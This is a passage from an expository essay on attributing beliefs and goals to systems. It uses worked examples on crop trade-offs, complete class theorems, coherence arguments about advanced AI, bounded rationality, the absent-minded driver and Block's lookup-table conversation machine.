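In both examples the tasks were known beforehand. The software instead fits a shape with corners to the measurements and infers the tasks from that shape. This makes it attractive for studying neurons, since nobody knows what most neurons are for. However, a triangle in the data is weaker evidence of three tasks than it looks. Suppose three ancestral finches with different beaks each left twenty descendant species, which have since drifted apart a little. The sixty species form three clumps, which make a triangle even if beak shape has never affected survival.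 In a statistical test that treated the sixty species as independent, such a neat triangle would seem very unlikely to be chance. But the data contain little more than three independent points, and three points nearly always form a triangle.

To support a claim about goals, biologists have to account for shared ancestry and measure performance. If birds near one corner crack seeds faster than the rest, that is separate evidence for the trade-off. Without such evidence, what looks like a compromise between three tasks may only reflect shared ancestry.

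### Weights on states of the world act as a prior

The farmer has to sow before he knows whether the year will be wet or dry. We can treat the two kinds of year as possible states of the world and the weights on their harvests as probabilities, because the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. A farmer who sows B then acts like someone who maximises expected harvest and believes the chance of a wet year is between 3/8 and 5/8.

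In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proved results of this kind, known as complete class theorems. In the simplest case, the states, observations and actions are finite in number, each action has a known score in each state, and the agent may choose at random. A policy is then non-dominated exactly when it maximises the expected score under some prior that gives every state a positive probability.

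These conditions matter because, if the available designs form a curve, a non-dominated design may be optimal only under a prior that rules out a state completely. In the root example with diminishing returns, a plant with no deep roots yields 10 in wet years and 0 in dry years, and no other design dominates it. But if dry years have any positive weight, the plant would do better with a few deep roots.

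The theorem covers policies that respond to evidence. Suppose early rain falls in 75% of wet years and 25% of dry ones, and the farmer sows after he has seen whether it comes. These are the average harvests for some of his possible rules:

| After early rain | Otherwise | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 8 | 8 |
| A | B | 9.25 | 5.75 |
| B | C | 5.75 | 9.25 |
| B | B | 7 | 7 |
| B | A | 7.75 | 3.25 |
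| C | A | 4 | 4 |

Always sowing B was a good compromise when there was nothing to observe, but the rule in the first row now dominates it. That rule also dominates the last two rules, which respond to rain the wrong way round.

Comparing the weighted sums shows that the first rule is best when the wet weight is between 5/14 and 9/14, or about 0.36 and 0.64. Bayes' rule gives the same limits. Early rain multiplies the odds of a wet year by three, and A is best once the probability of a wet year reaches 5/8, or odds of 5 to 3. For A to be best after early rain, the prior odds must therefore be at least 5 to 9, a probability of 5/14. The absence of early rain divides the odds by three, and the same reasoning gives the upper limit. A farmer can follow this rule without having heard of Bayes. He may have copied his neighbour, or tried different rules until he found one that he couldn't improve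 on.

The intentional stance seems to work in large part because limited resources force trade-offs, testing or selection removes dominated designs, and the remaining designs act as though they had a prior, updated it on evidence and maximised an expected score. This argument has to be assembled from results in statistics, optimisation and biology. McGregor and colleagues mention complete class theorems alongside their own formal account of the stance, but leave the connection for future work because their framework has no obvious counterpart to states of the world.

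For the argument to work, someone must also supply the list of scores. In the bean example, the scores are the tonnes harvested in each kind of year. If any scores were allowed, any behaviour would be non-dominated for some choice of them, just as any behaviour maximises some utility function.

### Weights do not separate beliefs from goals

A tonne of beans may be worth more in a dry year, when other farmers' crops have failed. The weight on each kind of year is then its probability multiplied by the importance of a tonne in it. A farmer who sows part of his field with A and part with B has weights in the ratio 5 to 3. He may think that wet years have a probability of 5/8 and that beans always fetch the same price. He may equally think that wet years have a probability of 4/5 and that beans fetch 2.4 times as much in dry ones, because

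(0.8 × 1) : (0.2 × 2.4) = 0.8 : 0.48 = 5 : 3.

The two farmers sow identical fields. Watching how they respond to early rain doesn't help tell them apart, because the rain triples the odds each gives to a wet year and so leaves their weights equal. Paying a bonus for beans in dry years doesn't help either, because it changes both farmers' weights by the same factor. This is the circle of belief and desire that Dennett noticed and the clam example illustrated.

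An observer who only wants to predict how these two farmers will sow can use the weights without knowing which part is belief. The distinction matters if something changes one part but not the other. Suppose both farmers come to believe a forecast that wet and dry years will be equally common from now on. The first farmer's wet weight becomes 1/2, so he should sow B, while the second farmer's becomes 1/3.4, or about 0.29, so he should sow C. The observer can now tell them apart, but only because he knows what they both believe.

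Natural selection mixes frequency and importance in the same way. Suppose the beans grow wild and the numbers in the first table are surviving offspring per plant, ignoring crowding. Over five years, four of them wet, a line of A plants multiplies by 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 2 = 20,000, and a line of B plants by 16,807. A line whose seeds grow into A two times out of three and into B otherwise multiplies by about 24,057, more than either.

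The ideal proportion is about 65% A. A mixture of A and B is consistent only with a weight of 5/8 on wet years, so an observer who took weights for beliefs would conclude that the plant "expects" five wet years in eight. The true frequency is four in five. The two differ because growth multiplies from year to year, so an extra seedling adds proportionally more when few survive. With the ideal mixture, it counts 2.4 times as much in a dry year as in a wet one, exactly like the second farmer's beans. The 5/8 weight therefore doesn't reflect a mistake about the weather, as the observer could have discovered by recording the rainfall.

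### One machine for two owners

Sometimes the scores measure how well a design satisfies different people. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties who jointly build a machine but disagree about what they want and how the world works. Each party scores a policy by its expected utility, calculated with that party's own utility function and beliefs. Critch assumes that the machine can draw a random number at the start and use it to choose one of several policies to follow permanently, which makes the set of achievable pairs of expected utilities convex. By the argument above, every Pareto-optimal policy then maximises a weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities.

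John Harsanyi's theorem about combining people's utilities suggests giving the machine a fixed weighted sum of the parties' utilities to maximise. Critch shows that this works when the parties share the same beliefs but can fail when they don't. In his example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks the cake has a 90% chance of looking red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance of looking green. Bob thinks the reverse. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 if the robot always splits the cake.

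No robot with fixed weights does as well for both. If its weights are nearly equal, it always splits the cake, and if they are unequal enough, it always favours the same person. To get 27 for both, a robot has to move weight towards whoever predicted its observations better. Starting from equal weights, a red image leaves Alice with nine times Bob's weight. If Alice and Bob disagreed just as strongly about a second image, and it was also red, the ratio would be 81 to 1.

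An observer who didn't know about the arrangement would think a tint in a picture had changed the robot's goals. Critch shows that the robot also behaves exactly like an agent with one fixed goal and the odd belief that either the world works as Alice thinks and her utility is the right one to maximise, or it works as Bob thinks and his is. He calls this mixing of "is" and "ought" somewhat unnatural, but suggests it might resemble what people experience when they seem to answer a moral question by looking at the world.

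The robot's policy is non-dominated only when judged by the parties' own beliefs. If the cake actually looks red half the time, each of them gets 15 on average, less than the 20 from always splitting it. Critch also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them. This rules out the most obvious remedy, which is for them to find out why they disagree so sharply before adopting the policy. A non-dominated policy can also be unfair, since a robot that serves only Alice is Pareto-optimal too.

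### From avoiding losses to having a utility function

Some writers on AI use a stronger version of this reasoning, known as a coherence argument, to predict what advanced machines will be like. They say that a capable agent will avoid dominated choices, and that an agent which avoids them must act as though it were maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Alice again, who now has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, one orange for two apples, and then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so she would have done better not to trade. In the first trade she valued an orange at four apples or more, and in the second at two or less, so no fixed exchange rate fits both.

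Yudkowsky extends this to uncertain outcomes. Agents that avoid dominated choices have to multiply the utility of each outcome by some number, and he would not call these numbers probabilities until he had proved which rules they must obey. He concedes that nobody can calculate a perfectly coherent policy for a complicated problem, but adds that a powerful machine may look coherent to people because they can't spot its remaining mistakes any better than it can. That may be true, but failing to find mistakes reflects the observer's limits and doesn't show which utility function the machine's choices fit. Without a utility function, the observer still can't predict what the machine will do next.

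The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects that coherence doesn't make an agent goal-directed. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), by the research group AI Impacts, summarises his reason as the problem of the vacuous utility function discussed earlier, that some utility function fits whatever an agent does. A companion piece, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), gives the example of a traveller who pays an airline and ends up back home. She has lost money, but nobody has exploited her, because she wanted the trip. A robot that only twitches might likewise prefer exactly that sequence of twitches.

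Shah is right about the logic. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts the argument as technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. The connection may be that the fruit example has content only because Yudkowsky assumed that Alice wants more fruit, which determines what counts as a loss. Selection determines this for wild beans, regardless of any preferences we might attribute to the plants, and training can do the same for a program if it rewards results. This supports expecting goals from systems that some process has graded on their results, but it doesn't prove that every intelligent system has goals.

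Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, attacks an earlier step. He finds that none of the theorems people usually cite shows that an agent risks making dominated choices if it doesn't maximise expected utility. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, but it isn't about dominated choices. Other theorems concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent can rank all its outcomes.

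Thornley doubts that assumption. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg with the dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Someone with this gap might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, losing the dollar. But their preferences don't force them to make both swaps, and they can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Thornley shows that, for agents who know which trades are coming and can plan ahead, this rule prevents all such losses and never requires them to act against a preference.

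Dominance itself is an incomplete preference of this kind. A farmer who refuses to weigh wet years against dry ones prefers one harvest to another only if it dominates. If he sows A in one field and C in another, he harvests 12 tonnes in total in either kind of year, but he would harvest 14 if he sowed B in both. If two managers ran the farm, one caring only about wet years and the other only about dry ones, both would gain by signing an agreement to sow B. *Why Not Subagents?* reports a similar, general argument that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to bind or change themselves in ways that make their preferences complete.

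Thornley's rule also protects the farmer, and it brings him closer to having a utility function. Once he has sown A in the first field, he has turned down the chance of 14 tonnes in both kinds of year, so he may no longer sow C in the second. He may sow A or B, and either choice fits a wet weight of 5/8, so to an observer he now looks more like a farmer who has that weight. Thornley's point about preferences still stands, because the farmer had no such weight before he sowed anything, and next season his choices may fit a different one.

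Incomplete preferences can also permit firm predictions. *Shape of Incomplete Preferences* explains that a common way to represent them is by a set of probability distributions, which theorists derive by separating convex sets, much as the line on the bean plot did. Suppose the farmer takes every wet weight between 0.4 and 0.6 seriously, and prefers one variety to another only if it scores higher at all of those weights. He has no preference between A and C, and adding half a tonne to A's harvests wouldn't give him one. But he prefers B to every other variety, so an observer can predict that he will sow B without knowing which weight, if any, is his.

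## Optimal behaviour with limited computation

A bean plant with a fixed supply of sugar can't grow all its roots to full size, and a chess program with three minutes for a move can't examine every line of play. Perfect play exists in chess, since from the opening position either one side can force a win or both can force a draw, but nobody has the computing power to find out which. An observer who predicts that a program will play perfectly therefore can't work out what those perfect moves are, and neither can the program. It is more useful to ask how well the program could play with the computing power it has.

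Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, raised this question about people in the 1950s. He argued that some constraints on a decision come from the person making it. He wrote that what theorists call the environment "may lie, in part, within the skin of the biological organism". A shopper with a poor memory has to plan around it, just as she has to plan around the shop's opening hours. Simon's best-known suggestion was that people satisfice, meaning they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that reaches that level.

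Satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough, can be the best thing to do. Suppose the boxes of crackers on a long shelf vary evenly in quality between 0 and 1, and a shopper loses 0.02 each time she reads a label. If the box in her hand scores t, reading one more label improves on it by (1 − t)²/2 on average. This equals 0.02 when t is 0.8, so she should take the first box that scores at least 0.8. On average she reads five labels and gets a box worth 0.9, or 0.8 after subtracting the loss from reading. Taking a box without reading any labels gives her 0.5 on average, and reading forty labels and taking the best box gives her about 0.18. An observer who ignored the loss from reading would see her leave better crackers on the shelf, and might conclude that she didn't care much about quality.

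Simon did not think that minds solve problems of this kind. According to *Resource Rationality* (Icard, 2023), Simon considered people's ways of handling hard problems somewhat arbitrary, and said that the study of bounded rationality is not the study of optimisation. Other researchers kept the idea of an optimum but applied it to programs instead of actions.

### The best program for a machine

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave a definition of bounded optimality in 1995. A program has bounded optimality if no other program that the same machine could run would do better on average in the same environment. Such a program may still make mistakes.

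Their example is a machine that sorts mail by reading handwritten zip codes. It can run several neural networks of differing speed and accuracy, one after another, and act on the most accurate answer it has so far. The machine jams if a parcel arrives before it has dealt with the previous one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a quick network takes one second and reads 70% of codes correctly, while a slow one takes three seconds and reads 95%. The table gives the share of parcels that each program sorts correctly in two different mailrooms.

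| Program | Three seconds for every parcel | Two seconds or five, equally often |
|---|---|---|
| Quick network | 70% | 70% |
| Slow network | 95% | 47.5% |
| Quick, then slow | 70% | 82.5% |

The slow network is best in the first mailroom, and running both is best in the second. On a machine twice as fast, running the slow network alone would do at least as well as any other option in either room. Icard reports that Russell and Subramanian derived the best sequences of networks for the general case. With a fixed deadline, the machine should run the most accurate network that can finish in time. When parcels arrive at random and either very fast or very irregularly, it should run several quicker networks in increasing order of accuracy.

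In the second mailroom, the best program sends some parcels to the wrong town even though the machine has a network that could have read the code. A program that avoided those mistakes would make more mistakes elsewhere. An observer who knows the networks and the mailroom can predict that most of the errors will happen when the next parcel follows after only two seconds.

Finding the best program is itself a computation, often as hard as the task the program has to do. If the shopper had to calculate her threshold of 0.8 before she bought any crackers, she would lose more than she gained, and working out whether to calculate it would take time too. Icard avoids this regress by having an outside theorist assess the programs. The shopper doesn't have to consider how much time or effort thinking takes, because she may have a good threshold out of habit, and sometimes the best program doesn't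 deliberate at all.

This resolves the regress but does not explain how a system came to have such a good program. The obvious explanations are selection and testing, but Icard notes that some researchers think a search too hard for any feasible computation is also too hard for natural selection. If they are right, an observer can more safely assume bounded optimality for a task with two or three adjustable quantities than for one with billions of possible programs.

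### Charging for computation

Russell and Subramanian's definition takes the machine's limits as given. Resource rationality, a term that Icard shares with the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, also allows a theorist to charge for the computation that a program uses:

value of a program = performance at the task − cost of running it.

Subtracting the value of the time a program uses can change which program is best. In the mailroom with three seconds for every parcel, a machine with no other work should run the slow network, because it gains nothing by saving time. If it could spend the saved seconds on other work, and each second were worth 0.15 of a correctly sorted parcel, the quick network would score 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55 and the slow one 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. The machine should then use the quick one.

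Icard uses "cost" to mean opportunity cost, the value of what the same resources would otherwise have achieved. A theorist who could list every use of a resource wouldn't need a separate term for this cost, because comparing whole programs would already account for it. But nearly everything a brain does uses time and energy, and nobody can list all of that, so it is more practical to assign a cost to each second or unit of energy.

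### A model with an information cost

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun proposed a general form for this cost in 2013, and Mattsson and Weibull had used the same form in 2002. The agent starts with a default probability d(a) for each action a, which describes what it would do without thinking. Thinking moves it to new probabilities p(a), at a cost proportional to

D = Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / d(a) ).

Information theorists call D the relative entropy. It is zero if the agent keeps to its defaults, and it grows as the agent moves away from them. The agent's choice probabilities are best when they maximise

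V = Σ p(a) U(a) − D/β,

where U(a) is the utility of action a, and a larger β means cheaper thinking. The solution makes the probability of each action proportional to its default probability times exp(β × utility):

p\*(a) = d(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z.

Z is the sum of d(a) exp(βU(a)) over all the actions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why this is the solution, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives U(a) = (ln p\*(a) − ln d(a) + ln Z)/β. Substituting this into V gives

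V = ( ln Z − Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / p\*(a) ) ) / β.

The sum is the relative entropy again, now measured from p\*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals p\*, so any other choice probabilities give a lower V.

An agent chooses between two actions with utilities 1 and 0 and equal default probabilities. At β = 0 it can't do any computation, so it picks the better action 50% of the time. At β = 2 it picks the better action 88% of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99%. With β = 2, the 88% policy has a value of about 0.72 after subtracting the penalty for computation. Always taking the better action has a value of only 0.65, because avoiding the remaining mistakes increases the penalty more than it increases expected utility.

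A strong habit can hide the agent's goal. If the default probability of the better action is only 10%, an agent with β = 2 takes it 45% of the time, and an observer who counted choices would think the agent slightly preferred the other action. If the difference in utility triples, the same agent takes the better action 98% of the time. Raising the stakes is therefore one way to distinguish a system's goals from its habits. Icard cites experiments in which people's choices became less random when more was at stake or when they had more time.

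In this model, a partly random policy can be the only best one. That was impossible when only success counted, so the penalty for computation must explain the difference. One agent first picks a rule, either "always choose the better option" or "always choose the worse option", with odds of 88 to 12, and then follows it. It incurs the full penalty for a definite choice under either rule, so its average value is 0.53, compared with 0.72 for an agent that randomizes each choice with the same odds.

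MacDermott and colleagues' imperfect predictors follow the same exponential formula, with every option equally likely by default. The information cost gives a reason to expect real systems to behave like those predictors, and it explains why serious mistakes should be rarer than minor ones.

Ortega and Braun justify the penalty with physics. Confining a single atom of gas to half its box takes at least kT ln 2 of work, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. They divide the box into cells, one for each action. Compressing the gas changes the probability of finding the atom in each cell from d(a) to p(a), and part of the work equals kT × D. They replace the rest of the work, cell by cell, with the disutility of each action. Icard calls this a substantive reinterpretation, and says that any real brain or computer will use more energy than the physical minimum. It must use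 far more, because at body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for a yes-or-no choice, and a human brain uses roughly 20 joules a second.

Mattsson and Weibull instead derive the formula from axioms, one of which is that the cost depends only on the probabilities, not on what the actions are. This seems too strong for a theory of thinking. Raising the probability of choosing the better option from 50% to 88% has the same cost whether the choice is between a ripe apple and a rotten one or between two chess moves, though the chess moves need far more calculation. The model measures how far an agent's choices move from its habits, and a single β can apply to two tasks only if they are about equally hard to think through.

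### Whether costs can excuse any behaviour

If an observer can freely choose how heavily to penalise computation, he can make any behaviour optimal. He can say that the man who walked into the lamp post did the best he could, because looking up would have taken too much effort. This is the vacuous utility function again, except that the observer fits the penalties to the behaviour instead of the goal. In the information model, he doesn't even need to adjust the penalties, because he can set the default probabilities equal to whatever the agent does and suppose that the agent is indifferent between its actions.

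Icard replies that a theorist must use the same conversion rate between resources and utility for every program, which makes it much harder to explain away behaviour that doesn't fit the model. For example, if an animal with equal defaults takes the better of two actions 88% of the time, β is 2. When the difference in utility doubles, the animal should take the better action 98% of the time. If it still does so only 88% of the time, the model is wrong. The theorist can also fix each default at the overall frequency with which the agent takes that action across all situations. The agent's average resource use then measures how much its actions reveal about the situation it is in.

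It is better still to measure the limits separately, as Richard Lewis and colleagues did in a 2013 study of reading. They showed people six strings of four letters and asked whether all six were words. One list contained "leil", so the right answer was no. Earlier research had established how long signals take to travel between the eye and the brain and how long people need to prepare an eye movement. Their model took these delays as fixed, which left only two free quantities, how much evidence a reader needs before moving on to the next string and how much they need before answering.

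Lewis and colleagues calculated the best values of these two thresholds for three pay schemes, rather than fitting them to the readers. The schemes rewarded speed and penalised errors in different proportions, and the resulting program closely matched people under all three. Like the program, people adjusted the time they spent on each string to the pay and spent less time on familiar words. Programs without the delays of human eyes and muscles would have earned more, but they matched the readers less closely. This is good evidence against the charge of excuse-making, because the limits came from other research and the thresholds were calculated from the pay schemes.

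Machado's (1993) experiment with pigeons also fits the idea, but is less conclusive. The birds pecked a left key (L) or a right key (R), and food became more likely the more evenly they produced all sequences of a given length. For single pecks, the best method is to alternate. For pairs, it is to repeat LLRR, which contains each of the four possible pairs once. For triples, it is to repeat a cycle of eight pecks, such as LLLRLRRR. The pigeons routinely learned to alternate and, with slightly more difficulty, learned the cycle of four. None learned the cycle of eight, and nearly all pecked in a way that was statistically indistinguishable from tossing a coin.

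Random pecking produces every triple about equally often in the long run, without requiring a bird to remember its place in a cycle. So it is a very good policy for a pigeon that can't remember eight steps. But the only evidence here that pigeons can't remember eight steps is that they didn't do it, whereas Lewis and colleagues knew the readers' delays in advance.

Limits on computation can also predict particular errors, which Stich thought the idea of rationality could not do. The psychologist John Anderson suggested in 1990 that people sort objects into categories to predict features they haven't seen yet. The ideal calculation considers every way of grouping the objects seen so far. There are 115,975 ways to group ten objects and about 52 trillion ways to group twenty, and Anderson could not carry out the calculation. He supposed instead that the mind keeps a single grouping and puts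 each new object where it fits best. If the first few objects are misleading, the mind commits to a poor grouping, so the order of the objects matters. Order does affect people in experiments, but it makes no difference to the ideal calculation. Other researchers later fitted the data even better with a partly random shortcut, so order effects support the idea that people use some shortcut but don't show which one.

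### The absent-minded driver

In all these cases an observer can say what the system believes and wants, if the description includes the system's limits. This can fail when memory is limited. The standard example comes from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein (1997). A driver is going home. The first exit leads to a swamp, which is worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, which is worth 4. If he takes neither, he ends up at a hotel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

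Without memory, he has only two fixed rules to choose from. If he always turns he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. Tossing a coin before he sets off to decide which rule to follow can't give him more than 1 on average. But suppose he chooses afresh at each exit and continues with probability c. He gets home if he continues once and then turns, and reaches the hotel if he continues twice, so his expected payoff is

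4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c².

The expected payoff is highest at c = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. He then ends up in the swamp a third of the time, gets home two times in nine and reaches the hotel four times in nine. Randomising at each exit is better than either fixed rule because it sometimes produces "continue, then turn", which a fixed rule can't do without memory. If he could remember whether he had passed an exit, he would get home every time, for a payoff of 4. Remembering would therefore raise his expected payoff by 8/3, but he would be better off without the memory if keeping it lowered his payoff by more than that.

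With c = 2/3, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times out of three, so three fifths of his arrivals at an exit are at the first. If he believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first exit, turning has an expected payoff of 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues and then follows his usual policy, he expects 2 from the first exit and 1 from the second, which averages 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, the same as turning. His belief and goal at the exit are consistent with what he does, but they would be equally consistent with always turning there, so an observer can't use them to predict that he continues two thirds of the time. To predict that, the observer has to consider the whole journey.

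Slightly better memory doesn't remove the problem. Icard describes a machine that must identify which of two equally likely coins is being tossed. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time and the second 90%. With a full record of 100 tosses, Bayes' rule would identify the coin about 99% of the time. But the machine has only two internal states, one for each guess. Its best fixed rule is to guess the first coin until a tail appears and the second coin ever after. This rule is right 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but barely better than chance after 500, because by then either coin will almost certainly have produced a tail.

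The machine does better if, after each head, it has about a 3% chance of switching back to guessing the first coin. It is then right about 77% of the time, however long the tosses go on. Its switches don't follow the evidence, even though its two states resemble beliefs about which coin it is watching. One head multiplies the odds in favour of the first coin by only 1.1, but instead of adjusting slightly, the machine usually keeps guessing the second coin and occasionally switches to the first.

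### When attributed beliefs can be updated

McGregor and colleagues show that, for systems without such limits, an observer can keep the attributed beliefs up to date using a rule that differs slightly from the ordinary one. In their framework, a system tries to succeed at least once and may not know whether it already has. Suppose a sailor adrift at sea radios for help, with a 90% chance that somebody hears her, and she can't receive a reply. The coastguard is now listening on channel A if somebody heard her, and is still on channel B if nobody did. By the ordinary rule, she should be 90% sure that the coastguard is on A. But she should make her next call on B, because that call matters only if the first one failed.

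She therefore acts as if she were certain that nobody had heard her. McGregor and colleagues' rule updates beliefs on what the system has done and sensed, and on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded. They call this value-laden filtering because the goal affects the belief. An observer who prefers the ordinary rule can instead treat the sailor as believing from the start in a slightly different world, where a second success is impossible. She is then 90% sure that another call can achieve nothing, and uses channel B because of the 10% chance that it can achieve something.

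With limited memory, either way of updating can fail. McGregor and colleagues show that updating still works if the set of policies the system can follow meets a certain condition. The condition is that, for any two policies in the set and any possible history of inputs and actions, the set also contains a policy that behaves like the first unless that history occurs, and from then on does what the second would have done after the same history. When this holds, an observer who attributes beliefs to the best policy in the set can go on updating them.

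This is because a system with such a set can always change one part of its plan without disturbing the rest. If a different continuation were better after some history, switching to it there would give a better policy overall, so the original policy would not have been the best. The best policy therefore stays the best as events unfold. McGregor and colleagues prove that this condition is enough, but it isn't necessary. They also describe policies that fail the condition but for which they believe updating still works, though they give no formal proof.

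The driver's policies don't meet this condition, because switching from "always continue" to "always turn" after the first exit requires memory, which he lacks. McGregor and colleagues use a version with an endless row of identical exits, where success means turning at the second. The best policy without memory is to turn at each exit with probability 1/2, which succeeds with probability 1/4. Once the driver has passed one exit, any updated belief must be that the next exit is the right one. Someone who believed that would turn there, but the driver still turns only half the time.

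McGregor and colleagues also describe a task on which updating fails for machines with any fixed number of memory states, not just for a driver with no memory. In a version with five symbols, the machine has to press a start button once and then keep repeating the last symbol it received. Five states are enough to store the last symbol, but the machine needs a sixth to record that it hasn't started yet. The best five-state machine, they argue, uses one state both for "not started" and for the symbol that is worth least, so it presses the start button again whenever that symbol appears. A five-state machine that hardly ever pressed the button again would do better after the start, but it would almost never have started. The key step is the claim that the first machine is the best of its size, and they argue for it only informally.

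In both examples the best policy is a compromise between situations that the system can't tell apart, and it remains a compromise even when an observer knows which situation the system is in. The observer can still describe the driver as having a map of the road, wanting to get home and being unable to tell the exits apart, and can calculate from this how often the driver will turn. But the observer can't attribute any new belief to the driver at the second exit.

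## Whether goal-directed behaviour requires goals and models inside

An observer can predict how often the absent-minded driver will turn by attributing a map of the road to him, and the prediction works whether or not anything in his head resembles a map. It is still natural to suspect that his head contains something like a map, because a system could hardly behave sensibly in many different situations without one. Philosophers have tested this suspicion by imagining systems that behave exactly like people but look up what to do.

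### Machines that look up the answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. English has a finite number of words and people type at a finite speed, so only finitely many strings of sentences fit into an hour. A very large team of programmers records every one in which one party's contributions make sense. They might give the machine a consistent personality by choosing the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

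Block imagines a machine that replies sensibly to anything because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. This view rules out only certain ways of producing behaviour, so Martians whose minds worked very differently from ours could still be intelligent.

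Christopher Peacocke described a similar case in 1983, which Byrne discusses in *Interpretivism*. A computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain. The computer stores a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do, given any past history and present stimulation, so the body behaves like a person in all circumstances. Peacocke thought the body had no beliefs or desires and was just a marionette. Byrne finds this debatable. He thinks the Martian setting and the distance are distractions, because our opinion of the body's mental life should stay the same if somebody shrank the computer to the size of a brain and put it inside the skull. That seems right, and the case then becomes Block's machine in a human body.

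Hanoch Ben-Yami replied to Block in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Unlike a person, the machine has no replies left after its hour is up. But Block had pointed out that people can't converse for five hundred years either, and that the programmers could prepare the machine for a conversation of any length. Block's answer works as long as storage is unlimited.

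### What limited memory rules out

Block estimated that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, each of which could be any of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. If the machine stores only one reply to each remark, only the other person's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities, but that still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

Even a very simple task needs an impossible table. Suppose a device receives one byte a second, which means one of 256 possible signals, and has to respond to what it has received over one minute. The number of different minutes is

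256⁶⁰ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴⁴.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table that used one atom for each entry would run out after 33 seconds.

Block accepted that his machine might be physically impossible. He was attacking a claim about what "intelligent" means, so the machine only had to be logically possible. The numbers support a stronger conclusion about what is inside actual animals and computers. If a real system responds well to most of the signals it could receive in a minute, it must be using a rule far shorter than the table, and such a rule can only work by exploiting regularities in the signals or in the task.

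The conclusion applies only to systems that respond well to a wide range of inputs. A device that mostly meets the same few situations can store an answer for each and handle the rest badly. Block suggested a similar hybrid that combines a modest store of conversations with a set of tricks. He thought it might do as well as most people, who get bored in long conversations and often stop listening.

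Herbert Simon and the AI researcher Allen Newell had described avoiding this kind of explosive growth as the task of intelligence. Block replied that anyone who adds this requirement to a definition of intelligence has already admitted that inner processes matter. He also doubted that the requirement was enough. He imagined a computer that predicts what a person will type by simulating every particle in their body. Its work grows only in proportion to the length of the conversation, but Block still denied that it was intelligent. This example is less useful for deciding what must be inside a system, because the simulation would include the person's brain, with whatever goals and models the real brain contains.

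A short rule need not contain goals or a model of anything. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitates a psychiatrist. It searches each sentence for key words and answers the one it ranks highest. The program contains no information about fathers, but if someone types that his father is afraid of everybody, it finds "father", which ranks above "everybody", and asks what else comes to mind when he thinks of his father. It can reply to any sentence, including ones nobody has written before. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

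A compact system can do its job well without a goal or a model inside it. The machine that balances a pole does its job as well as possible by multiplying the tilt by 3 and pushing back that hard. It doesn't represent an upright pole as a goal or predict where the pole will be. So although Weizenbaum's program soon fails if someone sets out to test it, this doesn't show that every compact system needs a goal and a model to do its job well. The best kind of program for a given machine, in the sense of bounded optimality, depends on the task and on what the machine can run.

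### Dennett's argument for inner representations

In *True Believers*, Dennett went further and argued from combinatorial explosion to a particular kind of inner organisation. Making a system slightly more capable, for example by having it recognise ten per cent more words, often increases its internal complexity by orders of magnitude. The brain has somehow avoided this. It is finite, compact and fast, yet it can learn new behaviours, words and theories almost without limit. Dennett inferred that it must represent things by a method that can be extended indefinitely. The only known example was human language, which builds unlimited sentences from a limited stock of words. He suggested that the brain may therefore have a language of thought, in which the inner state for each belief is built from parts much as a sentence is built from words. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended this view with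 more confidence.

Dennett summed up the argument as "what else could it be?" He thought this justified scientists in pursuing the hypothesis but not in being sure of it. In his view, no one could seriously doubt that people's behaviour follows a pattern we can describe in terms of beliefs and desires. He treated the claim that a matching pattern inside the brain produces the behaviour as a separate one, which someone could reject while still using the intentional stance every day. He also noted that every model of a language of thought proposed by then ran into a combinatorial explosion of its own.

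He was also cautious because language can make beliefs and desires look more like sentences than they are. If a customer asks for baked beans and the waiter asks how many, the customer will realise he had no number in mind. But people often have to state their beliefs and desires more precisely than they held them, and they stop noticing the difference. An observer who learns about beliefs mostly from what people say may then conclude that beliefs are stored as sentences.

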